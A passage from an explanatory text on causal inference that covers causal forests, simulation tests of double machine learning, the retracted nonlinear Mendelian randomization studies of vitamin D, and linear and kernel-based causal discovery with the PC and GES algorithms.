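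To estimate the effect for, say, a 70-year-old woman with diabetes, a causal forest gives each person in the data a weight that depends on how often its trees put that person in the same group as her. Regressing outcome residuals on treatment residuals with these weights gives the estimated effect. The forest can produce an estimate, with a standard error, for any combination of characteristics. The estimate is an average effect for people who resemble her, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same woman under the other treatment.

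Rehill reviewed 133 applied papers that used causal forests, collected up to April 2024. Of these, 72 relied on measured controls to deal with confounding and 54 used experiments. Rehill was surprised that so many papers relied on measured controls in fields such as economics, where researchers usually distrust that approach. Only 23 papers reported checking overlap, meaning that there are both treated and untreated people among those with similar characteristics. Another 18 reported a falsification test, such as estimating the effect of a made-up treatment or the effect on an outcome measured before treatment began. Most such tests concern the average effect, while the papers' main claims are about differences between people. A forest's estimate of the average effect can be believable even if its estimate is wrong for a subgroup in which nearly everyone was treated.

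### Tests on simulated data

Fuhr and colleagues tested these methods on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, with a true effect of 1. The confounders acted through linear, squared, product, cubic and step functions. The median estimates from double machine learning were off by about 3 percent with generalized additive models, 2 percent with random forests or neural networks, and 1 percent with XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Ordinary regression with linear controls was biased, and XGBoost without the residual step was even worse, so replacing a regression with machine learning can increase the error if the researcher skips that step.

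Performance depended on how well the algorithm suited the shape of the confounding. When confounding was U-shaped, double machine learning with the lasso did about as badly as ignoring the confounders. The lasso is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and drops weak predictors, so it can fit a curve only if the researcher supplies the squares and products. Additive models handled squares and cubes very well but were heavily biased when the confounders interacted. XGBoost did best with steps, and neural networks with interactions.

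Fuhr and colleagues examined 36 published applications of the method and found that the lasso and random forests were the most common algorithms. Researchers tried only one algorithm in 27 of the applications and repeated the random split in only eight. Fuhr and colleagues suggest comparing different algorithms and choosing those that predict the treatment and outcome more accurately. This comparison is possible because the treatment and outcome, unlike the causal effect, are observed.

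The advantage also shrank as the number of confounders grew. With 1,000 observations, the flexible versions were reasonably accurate up to five confounders and then got worse. With 50 confounders, random forests were no better than linear methods, though neural networks, XGBoost and additive models still were. Most of the gains from larger samples came between 20 and 500 observations. When confounding was truly linear, linear methods were among the best at every sample size.

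Because a few hand-picked examples can favor one method, Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, generated 3,000 data-generating processes at random, each with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome and six confounders. They compared two conventional methods (regression and propensity weighting) with two flexible ones (targeted estimation and a method based on Bayesian regression trees). In the most complex setting with 1,000 people, the bias exceeded 10 percentage points in 11.1 percent of processes for regression without interactions, 13.3 percent for weighting, and none for either flexible method.

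Their results on confidence intervals are more worrying for users of simple regression. The table gives the median percentage of nominal 95 percent intervals that contained the true effect, when confounders interacted in groups of up to three and the treatment effect was the same for everyone:

| Sample size | Regression without interactions | Targeted estimation with data splitting |
|---|---|---|
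| 100 | 89% | 96% |
| 500 | 74% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 94% |

The regression intervals got worse with more data because they narrowed around the wrong value. Splitting the data also mattered for the flexible method. In the simplest setting with 100 people, targeted estimation had a median coverage of 82 percent without splitting and 97 percent with it, compared with 93 percent for regression. Five of the six confounders in these simulations had only two values, so the results are better evidence about missed interactions than about missed curves.

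### Re-analyses of published studies

With real data the true effect is usually unknown, so a changed estimate doesn't show which method is right. The study of right heart catheters is a partial exception, because a randomized trial later examined the same device. The trial found that the device raised deaths in the hospital by 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.1 to 8.5. Keele and Grieve compared this with estimates of deaths within six months from the observational study:

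| Method | Estimated increase in deaths (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Regression | 6.3 |
| Matching, with and without regression adjustment | 7.3 and 8.3 |
| Balancing weights | 6.2 |
| Targeted estimation, five algorithms | 4.6 |
| Targeted estimation, random forest only | 3.8 |
| Causal forest | 2.6 |

The flexible estimates are closer to the trial's result, which Keele and Grieve take as evidence that the simpler models missed curves or interactions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the trial's interval includes every estimate in the table and the trial counted deaths over a different period. Keele and Grieve also tried the random-forest version of targeted estimation only after seeing how close the causal forest had come to the trial's result.

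The wider evidence is reportedly mixed. In one contest on simulated data, methods based on machine learning clearly won, but doubly robust versions did not outperform the others. A comparison across five real applications found little difference between machine learning and matching. In another study, which tried to recover an experimental result, doubly robust machine learning generally did no better than standard methods, including regression.

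Baiardi and Naghi applied double machine learning to three influential economics papers. The first was on the effect of corporate taxes on investment and entrepreneurship in 50 to 85 countries. Its negative estimates did not hold when the regression included all 12 controls at once. Double machine learning gave larger effects that were often statistically significant. The second paper linked the historical use of the plough to present-day gender roles. The estimated effect grew with the original instruments but was small and insignificant in a robustness check without them. In the third paper, on economic growth and tariffs that favor skilled industries, the effect shrank and often lost significance.

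So allowing for curves did not shift the results consistently in one direction. These studies also show that the method needs strong assumptions when the sample is small. Sixty countries are too few to estimate an arbitrary function of 12 controls, so the algorithm has to assume that only a few of the possible terms matter. If that assumption is wrong, a significant result could be due to a dropped confounder. Baiardi and Naghi see a benefit in replacing ad hoc choices of controls with a documented search, and this does help even if the search doesn't always find the right equation.

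They also re-examined two studies to see how effects differed, one on Fox News and the Republican vote share and the other on a randomized teacher-training program. In both, they used machine learning to find characteristics that the original researchers had not explored and that were associated with larger or smaller effects. Specifying all possible interactions by hand would have been impractical and produced many false positives.

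### Pretrained networks

Double machine learning trains new prediction models for each dataset. In 2025 several groups each tried training one neural network in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets whose causal effects were known. Given a real dataset, such a network estimates the effect without further training.

CausalPFN, by Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, was trained on simulated datasets in which the controls included every confounder. On standard benchmarks, it was more accurate on average than established estimators. Do-PFN, by Jake Robertson and colleagues, was trained on datasets from many different causal graphs and does not need the graph as input. It estimated effects accurately in synthetic case studies.

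The second result is easy to overinterpret. The two wage models at the start had the same correlations, but schooling affected wages in only one of them. With normal noise, no network could use data to distinguish the two models, so a network's answer would depend on how often each kind of graph appeared in its training examples. Using a pretrained network replaces an explicit assumption about the graph with the assumption that the training examples resemble the world, and that assumption is harder to inspect.

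### Hidden confounders, overlap and sample size

Flexible methods adjust only for measured variables. Suppose doctors in the drug example also give larger doses to patients whose illness is more severe in unrecorded ways, so that the noise terms e and u have a covariance of 0.3. Double machine learning then estimates the effect as −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, even with perfect predictions and unlimited data. Fuhr and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues that compared double machine learning with randomized advertising experiments at Facebook. The method came closer to the experimental results than a naive comparison did, but could not reproduce them because the data left out some of the information that Facebook used to target the ads.

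The choice of controls also remains a causal question. In the earlier example, controlling for house value, a consequence of wages, reduced the estimated effect of schooling from 0.3 to 0.16. If the noise is normal, double machine learning with the same control would also give 0.16. An algorithm that picks controls for their predictive power might select house value because it predicts wages well.

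Lack of overlap limits how precisely an effect can be estimated. Suppose the dose followed age almost exactly, so that e had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. With 1,000 patients, double machine learning would be centered on −0.5 but would have a standard error of about 0.32, so the estimate could be positive by chance. A regression with a linear control for age would give about +0.50 with a standard error near 0.02. It looks far more precise only because it treats the curve in age as variation in dose. The wider interval from double machine learning correctly reflects the uncertainty, since patients of the same age barely differ in dose.

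The doubly robust formula for yes-or-no treatments has the same problem because it divides by the probability of treatment. If only one in a hundred patients of some type gets the treatment, the formula multiplies that patient's prediction error by 100. Some researchers drop such cases, but the estimate then describes a different population. In the catheter study, Keele and Grieve's matching procedure retained only 1,547 of the 2,184 patients who received the device.

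### Adding curves to the treatment

Squares and splines of the controls reduce confounding, but squares of the treatment can create a problem that the straight line didn't have. As an earlier example showed, a quadratic regression can report a negative marginal effect for large shocks even when the true effect is positive everywhere. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller trace this to the weights. If the shock X has a standard normal distribution and g′ is the true marginal effect, the quadratic regression estimates the marginal effect at x as

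```
E[ (1 + X x) g′(X) ]
```

At x = 2, the weight is negative wherever X is below −0.5, which is 31 percent of the distribution. The regression uses the assumed parabola to extrapolate from the whole range of X to a single point. The estimate is correct if the curve is a parabola, but otherwise a large positive marginal effect among negative shocks can make it negative. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller report that the result extends to polynomials of any fixed order, so adding a cubic term doesn't remove the problem.

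Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects*, reply that negative weights aren't always harmful. Economists usually know something about the shape of an effect, and some shapes rule out a reversed sign. Suppose each shock with a negative weight can be paired with another shock that has the same marginal effect and a positive weight at least as large in absolute value. Under a further technical condition on the pairing, the estimate can be rewritten as an average with no negative weights. In one example, a shock of size x between 0 and 3 has weight x − 1, and the marginal effect is constant. Pairing each shock x below 1 with the shock x + 2 gives a combined weight of 2x, which is never negative.

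Kitagawa and colleagues don't argue that such pairs exist in most applications. In the quadratic regression, they exist if positive and negative shocks of the same size have the same marginal effect, because the weights at X and −X add up to a positive number. But in that case the coefficient on the squared term is zero, and the regression gives the same answer as a straight line. In the earlier example, where the true curve is −exp(−x), the marginal effect falls steadily, so no two shocks have the same marginal effect and no such pairs exist. The reply shows that a negative weight doesn't prove the sign is wrong, but it doesn't make the quadratic regression safe when the curve is unknown.

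Letting the slope differ between recessions and booms is a safer way to add flexibility. Interacting both the shock and all the controls with a recession indicator is equivalent to running two separate linear regressions. If the shock is independent of other influences within each state of the economy, each slope is an average of marginal effects with no negative weights. Each estimate includes the consequences of later switches between recession and boom, so it does not measure what would happen if a recession lasted throughout the period.

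## Nonlinear Mendelian randomization and the vitamin D studies

Economists can estimate separate slopes for recessions and booms when a new shock doesn't affect the current state of the economy. Medical researchers who wanted a separate estimate for people with low vitamin D had a harder problem, because their instrument affects vitamin D itself. Their solution failed because of an assumption that the ordinary linear analysis doesn't need, and they later retracted the finding it had led to.

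### Genes as instruments

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants as instruments. Parents pass on their variants at random, so people who inherit variants that raise vitamin D should otherwise resemble everyone else on average. If they also live longer, vitamin D is the likely reason, provided the variants don't affect survival in any other way. Researchers combine the variants into a genetic score and divide its association with the outcome by its association with vitamin D, the same ratio as in the scholarship lottery.

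People with little vitamin D in their blood die earlier on average, but poor health could cause both. Large randomized trials of supplements have generally found no benefit, but most recruited people regardless of their vitamin D level, so they could have missed a benefit limited to deficient people. In the genetic data from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers, 3.9 percent of people had less than 25 nanomoles per liter (nmol/L), the British threshold for deficiency. If an extra 10 nmol/L multiplied these people's odds of death by 0.69 and had no effect on anyone else, the average odds ratio would be about 0.985, which even a very large study could hardly distinguish from 1.

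Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2021) looked for such a benefit in *Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease*, published in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*. They had genetic data on 386,406 middle-aged people of European ancestry. The table gives their odds ratios per extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D:

| Vitamin D (nmol/L) | Share of UK Biobank | Death from any cause | Cardiovascular death |
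|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 3.9% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 25 to 49 | 40.2% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 50 to 74 | 41.6% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 75 or more | 14.3% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The 0.69 for death from any cause had a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.80. The paper concluded that vitamin D probably reduces mortality in people who have little of it. *Non-linear Mendelian randomization analyses support a role for vitamin D deficiency* (*European Heart Journal*, 2022) reported a similar curve for cardiovascular disease and predicted that raising everyone's vitamin D level to 50 nmol/L would prevent 4.4 percent of cases.

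### Why researchers can't simply split the sample

Selecting everyone with low vitamin D and computing the ratio for them is not a valid way to study deficient people, as an invented example shows. Half the population carries a variant that raises vitamin D by 10 nmol/L, and half of carriers and half of noncarriers are frail. Without the variant, frail people have 20 nmol/L and healthy people have 30. Twenty percent of frail people and 10 percent of healthy people die, and vitamin D has no effect on survival.

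Among people below 35 nmol/L, half of the noncarriers are frail and half are healthy, so 15 percent of them die. The variant raises healthy carriers to 40 nmol/L, so the only carriers left in this group are frail, and 20 percent of them die. The variant looks harmful in this group because of collider bias. The variant and health both affect vitamin D, so selecting people by their vitamin D makes the two related even though they are independent in the population.

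The statistician Stephen Burgess, who was the 2021 paper's corresponding author, had published a way around this problem with colleagues in 2014. The residual method has four steps:

1. Regress vitamin D on the genetic score.
2. Subtract the predicted genetic contribution from each person's vitamin D level. The result estimates what the level would be if everyone had the same score.
3. Divide people into strata by this adjusted level.
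4. Compute the instrument ratio within each stratum.

In the example, the method subtracts 10 from every carrier's level. All frail people then have an adjusted level of 20 and all healthy people 30. Carriers and noncarriers in the same stratum are therefore equally healthy, and the estimated effect is correctly zero.

### The hidden straight line

The subtraction is correct only if each unit of the genetic score adds the same amount of vitamin D for everyone. Suppose instead that the variant raises vitamin D by 20 percent, and that people's natural levels, without the variant, are spread evenly from 10 to 90 nmol/L. The average natural level is 50, so the average genetic effect is still 10, and the method still subtracts 10 from every carrier.

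A carrier with a natural level of 28 has a measured level of 33.6 and an adjusted level of 23.6, which is in the stratum below 25. A noncarrier with the same natural level stays at 28, outside the stratum. The stratum therefore includes noncarriers with natural levels up to 25 and carriers with natural levels up to about 29. If healthier people have higher natural levels, the carriers in the stratum are healthier on average than the noncarriers and die less often, and this difference in mortality appears in the estimate as an effect of vitamin D.

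The error can be large. In this stratum, carriers' natural levels average 2.1 nmol/L higher than noncarriers', and their measured levels average 6.0 nmol/L higher. If the risk of death falls linearly with the natural level, about a third of the confounded association (2.1/6.0) appears as a causal effect. The ordinary ratio for the whole population would still be zero, because carriers and noncarriers are equally healthy overall. The residual method allows the effect of vitamin D on mortality to be curved, but it requires the effect of the genes on vitamin D to be linear and the same for everyone.

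Tian, Mason and colleagues (2023) developed an alternative in *Relaxing parametric assumptions for non-linear Mendelian randomization using a doubly-ranked stratification method*. To make ten strata, the researcher sorts people by genetic score and divides them into groups of ten with nearly equal scores. The person with the least vitamin D in each group goes into stratum 1, the next into stratum 2, and so on. Every stratum then contains the full range of genetic scores.

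This method allows the genetic effect to vary, but it assumes that if everyone had the same genetic value, their ranking by vitamin D would be the same whatever that value was. A variant that raises everyone's level by 20 percent satisfies this assumption because it preserves the order. The assumption fails if the variant adds 2 nmol/L to a frail person at 30 and 8 to a healthy person at 28, because the healthy person then overtakes the frail one.

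### The re-analysis and the retraction

Burgess (2022) applied the new method to the UK Biobank data in *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates*. A unit of the genetic score was associated with 6.82 nmol/L more vitamin D in the lowest tenth and 34.14 nmol/L more in the highest, a five-fold difference. This variation is biologically plausible because the variants affect the production and breakdown of vitamin D, so they may change its level by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

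The residual method hid most of this variation. In eight of its ten strata, the association was between 18.7 and 19.6. The invented example shows how this can happen. Carriers in the lowest stratum have levels 6 nmol/L higher than noncarriers, although the variant adds only about 4, because the carriers also had higher natural levels. A researcher who compared strata to check whether the genetic effect was constant would have underestimated how much it varied.

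The apparent benefit for people with the least vitamin D depended on the method:

| Method | Odds ratio for death, lowest tenth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Residual, logarithm of vitamin D | 0.86 | 0.73 to 1.01 |
| Doubly-ranked | 0.97 | 0.75 to 1.25 |

Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal absolute changes, so it should reduce the bias if the genes change vitamin D levels by roughly the same percentage in everyone. Burgess also found that the genetic score was related to blood sugar and lung function within the residual method's lower strata, although it was unrelated to either in the whole population. One would expect this if the method had put carriers and noncarriers of unequal health into the same stratum.

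The original results also contained a warning sign. For cardiovascular death, the overall estimate was slightly harmful, while the estimate in every stratum was protective (the 1.00 in the table is rounded). The epidemiologist George Davey Smith discussed this discrepancy in 2023. If the estimates are causal, the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects in the strata, so it cannot lie outside their range. The estimates for death from any cause have the same problem. Weighted by the strata's shares of UK Biobank, the stratum estimates average about 0.94, but the overall estimate is 0.99.

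Ordinary associations can show this pattern, as in Simpson's paradox. Carriers can have lower mortality in every stratum but not overall if a larger share of them are in the strata with higher mortality. In the invented example, 24 percent of carriers and 19 percent of noncarriers are in the stratum below 25. Stratum membership therefore depends on the genes, which the adjustment was supposed to prevent.

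In August 2023, three medical researchers discussed the case in *Can Inadequate Corrections Turn Misinformation into Disinformation?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2023), asking whether a journal that fails to visibly correct known errors is spreading disinformation. That December, the journal retracted the paper and published a revised version by Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023) under the same title. The revised version applied the doubly-ranked method to the same 386,406 people. The overall odds ratio for death was still 0.99 per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.02, and no stratum showed a clear effect. Sofianopoulou and colleagues wrote that the earlier pattern would be "a logical impossibility" if all the estimates were causal. The *European Heart Journal* paper has also been retracted.

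The revised analysis no longer shows evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out. Burgess's interval for the lowest tenth runs from a 25 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 25 percent increase. That tenth averages 28.6 nmol/L and includes many people who aren't deficient, which could dilute a benefit limited to deficient people. Burgess doubts that dilution explains the whole difference, because the residual method's estimate also shrank after the log transformation.

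### Effects on age and sex

Vitamin D cannot change how old people are or which sex they were born. A method that finds such an effect must be biased, which makes age and sex useful negative controls. Hamilton, Hughes, Davey Smith and colleagues (2024) ran this test on UK Biobank data in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*. Ordinary Mendelian randomization estimated that vitamin D and body mass index (BMI) had effects close to zero on age and sex. With the residual method, vitamin D appeared to make people older in the lower strata. The doubly-ranked method mostly avoided that error, but with both methods vitamin D appeared to make people more likely to be male in the upper strata. For BMI, both methods gave clearly impossible effects on age and sex.

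The doubly-ranked method produced the largest error. In one stratum, it estimated that an extra 1 mmol/L of LDL cholesterol added 5.7 years to a person's age, while the ordinary analysis gave an estimate of −0.1 years.

Hamilton and colleagues also tested the methods on the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart attacks, which trials have largely established. More intensive treatment reduced heart attacks by 36 percent in trials where patients started with high LDL cholesterol, and by 15 percent in trials where they started with low levels. The doubly-ranked method gave the opposite pattern, with the strongest effect among people with the lowest cholesterol. The group called for a pause in publishing results from either method until there was reliable evidence that they worked.

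Burgess (2024) replied in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations* that the problem might be in the data. Only about 5 percent of the people invited to join UK Biobank did so, and their decision may have depended on age and sex, for instance because men and women retired at different ages. In a Norwegian study with a response rate of about 70 percent, the genetic associations with age and sex were much weaker. Burgess also pointed out that lowering LDL cholesterol helps at every level in both trials and genetic analyses, and that comparisons between trials can themselves be confounded.

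Burgess's answer to another criticism is less convincing. A paper Burgess co-wrote reported that higher triglycerides, a type of blood fat, multiplied the odds of dying from cancer by 2.57 in the lowest tenth and by 0.56 in the next. Burgess said two odd results were to be expected among more than 100 estimates. But if the confidence interval around 2.57 is right, a result this extreme would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. Burgess also explained that small changes in the sample can shift the doubly-ranked estimates substantially. This is more plausible, but it means the confidence intervals were too narrow. Burgess recommends repeating the analysis with a few people removed at random and averaging the results, adjusting for age and sex, and abandoning the analysis if the genes are substantially related to other confounders within strata.

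Wade, Timpson and colleagues (2024) also doubted that refinements could fix the existing methods. Their letter was about their own 2018 study of BMI and mortality, which had used a nonlinear method.

### The 2025 evaluation

Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* with simulations in which the exposure had no effect on the outcome. Both methods gave false effects when some variable changed the strength of the genetic effect and the exposure and outcome also had an unmeasured common cause. That variable and the common cause could be unrelated. The bias disappeared when no variable changed the strength of the genetic effect. A curved genetic effect alone did not bias the doubly-ranked method, and the paper includes a proof of this for the case where the effects of the genes and other causes add together.

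The second condition is hard to avoid because unmeasured confounding is the usual reason for using Mendelian randomization. To see whether the first condition is realistic, the group built a score for poor health from blood tests, lung function and medical history. The genetic effect varied with this score for five of six common exposures, and for vitamin D it was weaker in people in poorer health.

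The group then combined real genetic and exposure data with a simulated confounder and a simulated outcome that the exposure could not affect. The ordinary estimates were correctly null, but the doubly-ranked estimates were biased for all six exposures. The largest bias in any stratum was for vitamin D, where it exceeded the residual method's bias. This weakens the revised vitamin D study, which relied on the doubly-ranked method. But the simulated confounder was very strong, accounting for half the variation in the simulated exposure, so we can't infer from this simulation how large the bias would be in real studies.

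### What a safer method costs

Two-stage least squares can estimate a curve without assuming anything about how the genetic effect varies. Suppose the outcome is Y = aX + bX² + U, where X is vitamin D and the genetic score Z is independent of U. As with the scholarship lottery, the covariance of Z with Y gives only one equation for the two unknowns, a and b. The squared score supplies a second:

```
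Cov(Z², Y) = a Cov(Z², X) + b Cov(Z², X²)
```

The researcher can estimate every covariance from the data and solve for a and b without adjusting anyone's vitamin D level. The method still assumes that the curve is the same for everyone. Precise estimates are difficult to get because the vitamin D score explained only 4.7 percent of the variation in vitamin D levels in UK Biobank, and the equation with Z² contains little information if the squared score barely predicts X or X².

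Wang and Morrison (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Widespread genetic effect heterogeneity impacts bias and power in nonlinear Mendelian randomization*. Using data from 332,305 people in UK Biobank, they found strong evidence that genetic effects vary for BMI, vitamin D and alcohol consumption. Both stratification methods found an effect of BMI on age, and one test based on the doubly-ranked method found a curved effect of vitamin D on age. None of the nonlinear versions of two-stage least squares found an effect on age. But the quadratic version did not detect a curve in any of 24 exposure-outcome pairs. A more flexible version found curved effects of BMI, although its estimates were too imprecise to show their shape.

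Researchers can also divide people by something their genes don't affect. *Context-stratified Mendelian randomization* (2025) proposes natural subgroups such as regions. If average vitamin D differs between regions, comparing the regional estimates gives some evidence about the curve, though regions may differ in other ways that change the effect.

The linear estimate of 0.99 did not change after the retraction, but it could not show whether deficient people benefit from vitamin D. The residual method seemed to answer that question only because it assumed a constant genetic effect, and researchers' check of that assumption could not reliably detect when it was false. It is therefore important to check which relationships a flexible method still assumes to be linear or equal for everyone, and to test the method on an outcome that the treatment cannot affect.

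## What linear methods can learn about causal structure

Mendelian randomization starts with part of the causal graph already known from biology, since genes can affect vitamin D but vitamin D can't change a person's genes. For most sets of variables, nobody knows this much, and causal discovery tries to infer the graph from the data. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) divides the methods into three families. Constraint-based methods test which variables are independent, score-based methods compare how well whole graphs fit, and the third family uses the form of the equations. With continuous data, the first two families have usually assumed linear equations and normal noise.

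### Graphs that imply the same independences

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a scholarship lottery affects wages only through schooling, and schooling and wages have no common cause. Then among people with the same schooling, knowing who won the lottery doesn't help predict wages.

This reasoning relies on the causal Markov assumption to link the graph to the data. Under this assumption, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The assumption applies only if the variables include every common cause of any two of them.

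Different graphs can imply the same independences:

```
lottery --> schooling --> wages
lottery <-- schooling <-- wages
lottery <-- schooling --> wages
```

In all three graphs, the lottery and wages are related, but independent given schooling. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences, as these do, form a Markov equivalence class. Tests of independence can identify the class but can't determine which graph in it is correct.

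If both arrows instead point into schooling, the lottery and wages are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same schooling, as carriers and health were among people with low vitamin D. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider. Methods that rely on independence get their information about direction mainly from colliders.

### The PC algorithm

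The best-known constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. For example, suppose that, with all variables in standard units, a scholarship lottery and ability each raise schooling by 0.5, and schooling raises wages by 0.6. Ability affects wages only through schooling. The algorithm is given the correlations but not the graph.

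It relies on partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables after removing the linear influence of others. With one variable Z held fixed, the formula is

```
r(XY|Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)]
```

If all variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. PC then proceeds as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables by an edge without an arrowhead. Four variables give six edges.
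2. Remove the edge between any two uncorrelated variables. The lottery and ability have a correlation of zero, so their edge goes.
3. For each remaining pair, hold fixed one variable that is still connected to either of them. The lottery and wages correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but with schooling fixed the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. That edge goes, as does the one between ability and wages.
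4. Repeat with two variables held fixed, then three, until no pair has enough neighbors left. Here nothing more changes.
5. Find the colliders. The lottery and ability are both connected to schooling but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding schooling fixed. Both arrows must therefore point into schooling.
6. Orient any other edge that has only one possible direction. An arrow from wages to schooling would make schooling a collider between the lottery and wages, but PC separated those two by holding schooling fixed. The arrow must run from schooling to wages.

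PC has recovered every arrow from correlations alone. It can't do this in the original wage model, where ability also affects wages directly. In that model every pair of variables is connected, no partial correlation is zero, and PC returns three edges without arrowheads. Six graphs are consistent with this result, including some in which wages determine schooling.

Sample correlations are never exactly zero, so PC needs a statistical test. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use a classic one by the statistician Ronald Fisher. With n observations and k variables held fixed, PC keeps an edge at the 5 percent level if

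```
√(n − k − 3) × |½ log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]| > 1.96
```

With 400 people and one variable held fixed, PC treats any partial correlation smaller than about 0.10 as zero. Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that for normal data PC finds the correct edges, ignoring direction, as the sample grows. This holds even if the variables outnumber the observations, as long as each variable has few neighbors and the nonzero partial correlations are not too small.

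Mistakes can spread because each edge removal affects which tests come later. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) notes that in finite samples PC may find colliders that contradict each other. In that paper's implementation, the resulting graph then depends on the order of the tests.

### Effects that cancel

PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the population follows from the graph. This assumption can fail when causal effects happen to cancel. In the wage model, ability raises wages by 0.15 through schooling. If its direct effect were −0.15 instead of 0.4, ability and wages would be uncorrelated, even though ability affects wages both directly and through schooling.

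PC would remove the edge between ability and wages in step 2 without holding schooling fixed. It would therefore treat schooling as a collider and draw an arrow from wages to schooling, the reverse of the true direction.

Spirtes and Zhang, in *Causal discovery and inference*, defend faithfulness partly on the ground that exact cancellation is improbable. If the coefficients were drawn from any smooth distribution, its probability would be zero. But near-cancellation can mislead PC in a finite sample. With a direct effect of −0.10, ability and wages correlate at 0.05. In a sample of 400 people, PC would miss this correlation about five times in six and usually reverse the arrow between schooling and wages, giving the researcher no warning. With 10,000 people, it would almost certainly detect the correlation and no longer draw that arrow.

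### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods replace the sequence of tests with a single measure of fit. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. Greedy equivalence search (GES) looks for the equivalence class with the highest score. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges in the same way.

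David Chickering proved in 2002 that these two phases are enough to find the true class in the large-sample limit, if there are no hidden common causes. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a faster version has handled up to a million variables.

The guarantee is less reassuring in finite samples. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, ran GES on simulated datasets of 10,000 observations and found that it returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. Its graphs also scored worse than the true one, so the search had stopped before reaching the best score. Their version of GES removes edges as soon as doing so improves the score, and it recovered the graphs more accurately.

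GES and PC share a more basic limit when the model is linear and normal. An arrow between two variables with correlation r raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) log(1 − r²), whichever way it points. To see why, let X have variance one and let Y = 0.5X + N, where N is independent noise with variance 0.75. Rearranged as a regression of X on Y, the model becomes

```
X = 0.5 Y + M,   M = X − 0.5 Y
```

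The residual M is uncorrelated with Y, because 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If X and N are normal, Y and M are jointly normal, so being uncorrelated makes them independent. The second equation is therefore a valid structural equation with independent noise, and it gives the same data distribution as the first. The same argument applies to every graph in an equivalence class, so when the equations are linear and the noise is normal, no method can narrow the graph down further than its class.

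### What a curve does to PC

Suppose Z is standard normal and affects two other variables through a curve:

```
X = Z² + e1
Y = Z² + e2
```

X and Y each equal Z² plus a noise term, and the noise terms are independent with variance one. The true graph has arrows from Z to X and from Z to Y, and none between X and Y. But X and Y are both uncorrelated with Z, because each is on average just as high when Z is −2 as when Z is 2. X and Y have a correlation of 2/3 with each other, because they share the term Z², which has variance 2.

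With these correlations, PC removes both true edges in step 2 and keeps the false edge between X and Y. Adjusting linearly for Z doesn't change X or Y, so their partial correlation is also 2/3, although they are independent given Z. If Z also had a linear effect on both variables, PC would keep the true edges as well as the false one.

More data don't remove the false edge, because its test statistic grows from about 8 with 100 observations to 25 with 1,000. GES with the linear score makes the same mistake. With 1,000 observations, the false edge raises the log-likelihood by about 294, against a penalty of 3.5, while in a large enough sample the edges to Z raise it by less than their penalty. The two methods agree because both use only the correlations, so their agreement isn't evidence that the graph is right. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) reports a close mathematical connection between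 constraint-based and score-based methods for normal data.

### Testing independence without straight lines

A researcher can use PC without assuming linear equations by keeping its six steps and replacing partial correlation with a test that allows nonlinear relationships. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) introduced a popular one. The test is based on the theorem that X and Y are independent given Z exactly when no function of X and Z is correlated with any function of Y and Z, once each function's average at each value of Z is subtracted from it.

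Because no one can check every function separately, the test uses a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two observations are. It removes from X and Y what a flexible regression on Z predicts, then checks whether pairs of observations that are similar in what remains of X also tend to be similar in what remains of Y. In the example, the regression finds the curve Z² and leaves e1 and e2, which are unrelated, so PC drops the false edge. A kernel test with nothing held fixed also detects that X depends on Z, so PC keeps both true edges.

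Zhang and colleagues simulated graphs of four variables connected by random smooth curves, with 100 to 700 observations. PC found the correct equivalence class clearly more often with the kernel test than with partial correlation. When they simulated linear relationships with normal noise, partial correlation missed far fewer true dependences than the kernel test. The kernel test also missed more dependences as more variables were held fixed, which is a serious problem for large graphs.

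### Why every test needs an assumption

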